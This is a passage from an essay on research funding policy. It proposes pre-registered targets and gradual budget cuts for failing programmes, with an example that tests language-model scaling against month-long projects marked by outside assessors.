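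Their proof assumes that the search has no fixed costs. A laboratory pays rent and salaries even if it runs one experiment a year, and at some point that experiment is not worth the cost of staying open. The model also assumes a researcher who responds perfectly to bad news, whereas the students in Staw's study gave more money to a failing division. The model is therefore a good reason to reduce a programme gradually, but it gives little reason to trust the programme's leaders to do so.

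A review can take account of both dangers if failure reduces a programme's share of the budget instead of closing it. Before the programme starts, its supporters would state the date by which they expect an even chance of success, the compute they need and intermediate results that a dead end would be unlikely to produce. The funder would review the programme on that date, or earlier if it had used the stated compute. Missing every target would double the odds of a dead end, and the funder would recalculate the shares, though a single missed deadline rarely justifies drastic change. A foundation that had given its main programme a 20 per cent chance of being a dead end would raise that to 33 per cent. In the earlier example with an untested backup, the backup's best share would rise from 28 to 36 per cent.

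Supporters of language models, for example, could predict that after a hundredfold increase in training compute, a model will complete 80 per cent of a set of month-long projects. If it completed only 20 per cent, the funder would move a share of the budget, stated in advance, to other approaches. People outside the company would choose and mark the projects, which would have to include work whose quality is hard to check automatically, because critics expect the method to fail there.

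Supporters will sometimes have good reasons to change a condition. A test may turn out to be faulty, or a shortage of chips may prevent the planned training run. The funder can set a new date if supporters report the problem before they see the result. If they report it only afterwards, the funder should count the target as missed and let them propose a new one for the next review. The person who chose the programme should not decide which case applies, because they could find an excuse to waive the condition.
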